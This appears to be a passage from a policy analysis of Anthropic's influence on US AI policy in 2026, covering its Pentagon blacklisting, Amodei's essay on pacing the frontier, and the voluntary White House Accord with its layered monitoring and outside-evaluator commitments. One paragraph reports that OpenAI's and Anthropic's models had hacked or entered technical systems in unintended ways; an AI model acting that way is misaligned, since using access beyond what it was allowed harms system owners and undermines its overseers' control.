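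There is little sign that Anthropic's requests did worse after February 2026, as they should have if the dispute made officials less receptive. The June 2026 order went further on voluntary testing than the 2025 Action Plan, and neither included compulsory testing or a halt to chip sales to China. In April, less than two months after Trump's order, Amodei talked with senior White House officials about working together on Mythos, and the National Security Agency began using the model.

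OpenAI is a useful comparison because it did what the Pentagon wanted. Yet its June request to strengthen CAISI did not restore the centre's public role, so cooperating evidently did not ensure that officials followed OpenAI's advice on testing.

Even so, the dispute may have reduced Anthropic's influence in ways these outcomes don't show. Mythos gave officials a new reason to deal with the company just after the break, which could have hidden the damage. One sign of that damage may be that the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher. The June export-control directive hurt the company more, but another department issued it, for a different official reason.

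The blacklisting could also change what other companies are willing to say. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, presumably for other AI companies and defence contractors. Trade associations told her that their members feared similar treatment. The appeals court's ruling adds to the risk, because officials may now use the law against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. If labs keep their objections to themselves, officials will hear less unwelcome advice, some of which will be right.

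### When rival labs agree

A lab that officials distrust might do better if its rivals make the same request. Suppose an official thinks a measure has a 10% chance of being good, and each lab is twice as likely to endorse a good measure as a bad one. If three labs endorse it independently, the official's estimate should rise to 47%. If two of them are only following the first, it should rise to 18%. An official who started at 1% would reach just 7%, even after three independent endorsements. (These numbers are invented.)

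Amodei's essay of 12 September, "We Must Pace the Frontier", came close to testing this. He called for government regulation and slower development of the most advanced systems, to give researchers time to understand the dangers. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI, 2026) describes his three steps: outside evaluators working inside each lab, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match that commitment, and Musk posted "Dario is right".

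The endorsements did not persuade Trump, who called fears about AI risk "a hoax". On 14 September he wrote that his presidency was the only safety guardrail AI needed and that slowing down would help China, according to The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*. Anthropic's Tom Brown met officials the next day, but the Pentagon said its position on the company had not changed.

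The headlines overstated how much the labs agreed. On the day of that meeting, Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang said at a conference that AI companies would pace their technology safely without regulation. Altman had endorsed a slower pace, but not the rules Amodei wanted alongside it. A president who opposed new rules could cite the head of OpenAI for support.

The endorsements also required little of the leaders who made them. Musk gave up nothing by posting three words, and Altman's promise about evaluators did not commit OpenAI to slow down by any particular amount. Altman's and Amodei's views were not independent either, given their companies' recent safety talks. Trump's response shows that the leaders of three labs could not change the mind of a firmly opposed president, but not how a united request for a specific rule would affect undecided officials.

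### What the White House Accord contains

On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. The executives were Amodei, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Nvidia's Huang. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

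The companies agreed to four layers of oversight. They will monitor their models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge. The table compares this with the essay.

| What Amodei asked for | What the Accord contains |
|---|---|
| Government regulation | Voluntary commitments that could later become law |
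| Outside evaluators working inside each lab | An outside auditor or evaluator for each company |
| Industry coordination on a slower pace | Regular meetings on safety standards, but no limit on pace |
| Global cooperation | Commitments by American companies only |

Only the item on outside evaluators is a close match, and even there the Accord is weaker. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Each company can therefore look for a lenient evaluator, the problem Anthropic had warned about in June. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

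The match on outside evaluators is weak evidence that the essay influenced the Accord. Anthropic's June framework and the FRONTIER Act had already included the idea, so officials could have found it in either. Before signing, Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised to bring in outside evaluators. This part of the agreement could change more at a company that had made no such promise.

The summer's security incidents explain some of the text better than the essay does. The companies agreed to make sure their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had done. After those incidents, officials would have had reason to want some response from the industry even if Amodei had written nothing.

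The midterm elections, five weeks away, gave the White House another reason to act. A researcher's angry resignation from Anthropic had just brought fears about AI to a much wider public, and Lutnick was eager to counter negative messages about the technology before the vote. A signing ceremony with the industry's best-known executives served that purpose without requiring Trump to accept the regulation he had rejected two weeks earlier. On the same day he ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which also suggests he was thinking about presentation.

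The essay may still have affected the timing. Together with Altman's and Musk's replies, it made AI safety a subject the White House had to address that month. But the incidents and the election could probably have produced a similar agreement without it. The Accord also leaves out the essay's two distinctive requests, binding rules and a slower pace.

Amodei's signature is also evidence of how differently parts of the government treated Anthropic. In February Trump had written that the government would never do business with the company again, and four days before the ceremony an appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of it. Amodei was still included when the president wanted the industry's support for a voluntary agreement.
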